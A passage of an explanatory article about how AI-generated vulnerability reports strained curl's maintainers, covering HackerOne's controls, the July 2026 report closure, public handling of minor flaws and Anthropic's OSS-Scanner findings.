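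Automatic closures could help more. HackerOne's AI agents now handle close to half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that do not apply. Lee wrote that they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions. A person reviews the case if the reporter comments on it, and the program can reopen any report. When HackerOne paused the IBB, it promised open-source projects free AI-assisted triage, but Lee did not say whether those projects get the automatic closures.

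*The pressure*, written before HackerOne expanded automatic closures, describes Stenberg spending almost all his days on the reports in curl's HackerOne queue, checking claims, writing patches and drafting advisories. Automatic closures could spare him some duplicates, but he would still have to do this work for the accurate reports, which had become curl's main burden. The only HackerOne control that curl is known to have used against these reports was a blunt one, pausing the submission form for all of July.

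In October 2026, HackerOne gave programs more control over who could submit reports and how many they received. Lee said these controls were for public programs in general, not just those that pay. They come closest to what Stenberg had asked for 14 months earlier, but in the month HackerOne released them, curl began sending minor flaws, which make up most of its reports, to public GitHub issues.

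## Who pays for checking the reports

HackerOne can limit how many reports reach a project, but somebody still has to check the ones that arrive. Stenberg's wider complaint is that maintainers do this work, while everyone else involved in a false report loses little or nothing. The sender spends a few minutes with a chatbot, and the company behind the chatbot loses nothing if the answer is wrong. HackerOne hosted the program, but curl's team did the checking. "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time", Stenberg wrote of the senders in the May 2025 post that Willison reproduced.

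On a slide in his October 2026 talk for Netnod, Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes. The half hour is an assumption, and Contrast sells security software. But even at three minutes per finding, checking would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

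### The cost of a report in 2025

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg estimated that three or four members of the curl security team each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report, a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. The checking time for each real vulnerability is that total divided by the share of reports confirmed as real, which fell from about 15% to about 5% in 2025.

| | Low estimate (person-hours) | High estimate (person-hours) |
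|---|---|---|
| One report | 1.5 | 12 |
| One real vulnerability, at a 15% confirmed rate | 10 | 80 |
| One real vulnerability, at a 5% confirmed rate | 30 | 240 |
| A week with eight reports | 12 | 96 |

These figures are rough and assume that a false report takes as long to check as a true one. But the threefold rise in checking time per real vulnerability holds however long each report takes, because it depends only on the confirmed rate. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, gave Axios a similar figure in 2026 of two to eight hours of a maintainer's time, which nobody had budgeted for.

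The bounty had paid about $1,150 per vulnerability. At the $72 an hour implied by Contrast's figures, 30 hours of checking is worth about $2,200, so even on the low estimate, the maintainers' time in 2025 was worth more than the reward.

Stenberg works on curl full time, so losing three hours to a false report still left him time for other things. He wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, so a single false report could take up all the time one of them had that week. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote.

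Stenberg also complained of the "emotional toll" of dealing with "mind-numbing stupidities". When he ended the bounty, he wrote that the endless slop was "hampering our will to live". The hours in the table don't measure this toll, but it matters for a project that depends on people choosing to work on it in their spare time.

### Careless use of AI

Stenberg blames people more than the technology for this burden. According to LWN, he told the FOSDEM audience that humans were the problem and would keep submitting AI-generated reports if marketers said it worked.

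In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) also called the hype around Anthropic's Mythos "primarily marketing". Anthropic had said in April 2026 that the model was too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. Someone with access used it to scan curl, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that the curl security team spent several hours on them and agreed with one, of low severity. But this was one scan of a program that other AI tools had already searched, and he wrote in the same post that AI analysers were significantly better than any traditional ones.

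Stenberg had never ruled out AI tools. In January 2024 he suspected that even a tiny human check would make them much more useful. Curl's 2025 policy let people use AI to write code as long as the result was good, according to Open Source Security's *curl vs AI with Daniel Stenberg* (2025).

Joshua Rogers, an Australian security researcher, showed Stenberg what such a check could do. In September 2025, Rogers reported a flaw in curl's code for krb5-ftp, a way of logging in to file servers. The report was accurate, but nobody could exploit the flaw because the surrounding code was broken too. The maintainers removed the feature, as Stenberg (2025) explained in *A new breed of analyzers*. Rogers then sent a long list of possible problems he had found with several AI tools. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings". By early October he had merged 22 fixes and had more than twice as many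 findings left to go through. Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?* put the number of real bugs at 50.

Curl's maintainers have since used AI heavily themselves. By May 2026, scans with tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. The maintainers also use AI tools alongside human reviewers to check proposed code changes. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *A human in control* that these tools often find another problem or two after the human reviewers have no more objections. In the same post, he called it rude to paste long AI-generated text into a discussion between people.

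Aisle is close to Stenberg's ideal. By October 2026, its engineers had found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else, and had contributed several dozen code changes. Stenberg had complained in January about reporters who argued over their findings but would not help with a fix.

### Why accurate reports are harder work

As AI tools improved, accurate reports replaced slop and arrived in much larger numbers. On 14 May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it received over two months two years earlier, according to *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, one of Stenberg's weekly letters. Later that month, in *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that curl was averaging more than one report a day.

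If each report still took 1.5 to 12 person-hours, seven a week would take 10.5 to 84, compared with 3 to 24 for the two a week that curl received in early 2025. Each real vulnerability now took less work to find, because the confirmed rate had recovered, but the total work had more than tripled. The true increase was probably larger, since Stenberg says better reports take longer. A maintainer can close a false report once the claim is disproved, but an accurate one may need days of assessment and then, if the flaw is real, an advisory, though the fix itself is usually quick.

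Several people often run the same tools and find the same flaw, so the team also receives detailed duplicates. More than 40% of reports describe ordinary bugs, which still need fixing. Reports now run to hundreds of lines, with repetitive explanations. Many include working code to trigger the problem, which Stenberg welcomes, but few include a fix.

Other work suffered, and in early June Stenberg apologised to curl's mailing list for not having merged more of the changes contributors had proposed, according to *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and in *The pressure* he wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours. He was also worried about his colleagues.

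### The July closure

On 15 June 2026, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July. The team would pause its HackerOne form, ignore reports sent by email, and start accepting reports again on 3 August. Customers with paid support contracts would still get full service. Anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August or buy a contract.

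Curl issues its own CVE numbers, and organisations that do so must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg accepted the risk of missing that deadline, reasoning that the body above curl in the CVE system could issue a number in an emergency. No such emergency came up. He received one report at his private address and ignored it, and the maintainers returned to the features and code they had been neglecting. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the decision "possibly our best project decision in a long while".

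Stenberg had feared an avalanche of reports when the form reopened. The first arrived after 30 minutes, but only seven came in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity, according to *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. That was about the usual rate, so people had evidently not saved up a month of findings to send at once. Some may have lost interest, in which case any real flaws they had found stayed in curl.

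### Minor flaws in public

The relief ended in October, when curl received about ten reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The security team responded with its policy of handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public GitHub issues, which took effect on 26 October. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had quickly turned out to be less than high severity, so the policy makes most of the work public.

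Stenberg conceded that this does not reduce the work per report. He hoped outsiders would help assess the claims and check the fixes. Whenever curl publishes a vulnerability, many researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fix, and he wanted them to do this before the release.

He also admitted that the policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. Curl used to merge early fixes for minor flaws without mentioning security, but attackers can now read a description of the flaw before there is a fix. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* that curl does not send the details to the CVE database until release day, perhaps several weeks later. People who rely on that database may therefore learn of a flaw well after an attacker who watches curl's GitHub page.

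### Forty-five findings in one email

The new policy soon had a large test. At the end of October, Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses its own machines to search important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, Anthropic sent an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities in curl, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. The email separately listed 23 ordinary bugs.

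In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg gave the maintainers' verdict on the 45:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Several of the findings came with proposed patches. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg published his post on 18 November.

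By the July 2025 estimate, checking 45 reports would take about 68 to 540 person-hours. The maintainers reached a first verdict on all of them within two weeks, so the real figure was probably closer to the low end. Anthropic paid for the scan, but Stenberg had to turn the findings into GitHub issues, which he spread over several days to spare the team. He thought the reports were high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

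### Can curl ignore them?

Some opponents of AI tell Stenberg to ignore any report produced with its help. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg answered that a real flaw endangers users no matter who or what found it, and that pretending otherwise would be close to a betrayal. Open-source licences generally come with no guarantees, so the curl project has no legal duty to fix flaws. But he and a few colleagues sell support for curl under contracts that require them to provide secure releases.

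This answer is much stronger than it would have been in May 2025, when curl had not yet received a valid report made with AI. If the team could have recognised AI reports then, it could have ignored them all without missing a real flaw. By October 2026, all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, so ignoring AI reports would have meant ignoring every report.

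The maintainers also considered dismissing all low-severity flaws. But the CVE system has an appeals process, and if they refuse to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, someone else will. They decided instead to set a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg particularly wants to exclude flaws that depend on combinations of options that nobody would use in practice.

### The value of free findings

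A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, saw the reports more favourably. In a comment on *High-Quality Chaos*, he wrote that projects were clearing a long backlog of old bugs, some dating back more than ten years, before attackers could exploit them. He expected this to lead to fewer bug reports and fewer urgent releases later.

Stenberg partly agrees. "Fixing bugs and problems is good", he wrote in *The pressure*, and he has said that the wave will probably slow down eventually. But he points out that developers keep adding new flaws as they change the code. Many of the latest findings are problems no user has ever run into, so fixing them does less good for much the same work.

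OSS-Scanner had also produced a much more valuable finding. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to report that curl could keep using memory after releasing it. A malicious server could exploit this to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, although Stenberg thought a successful attack was very unlikely. The curl security team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, and Stenberg called the report "awesome".

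That flaw also shows the risk of closing for a month. If Tong had found it in early July, curl would not have read the report until August, and attackers with similar tools could have found it in the meantime. When the closure ended, Stenberg did not know whether it had exposed anyone, but said he would be surprised if it had.

### What Stenberg wants companies to pay for

In *The pressure*, Stenberg asked companies that use curl in commercial products and services to help pay for more developers to share the work, above all by buying support contracts. He admitted that this would come too late to help much in the short term, and he did not expect companies to change. He envied projects that had shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them afterwards received enough money to hire several full-time engineers.

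Stenberg has a financial interest in these support contracts, but they do suit the problem because they pay the people who check and fix flaws, whereas a bounty pays people to find them.

The July closure gave companies a reason to pay for support, since only paying customers could get help that month. None signed up. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also have been unaware of the closure, or the 16 days' notice he gave may have been too short for them to sign up.

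Apple has included curl in its desktop operating system since 2001 and later used it in its phones, tablets and watches. It has never sponsored the project or become a customer, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *25 years on Apple computers*. He added that this was Apple's "choice and right", since curl's licence lets anyone use the software for free.
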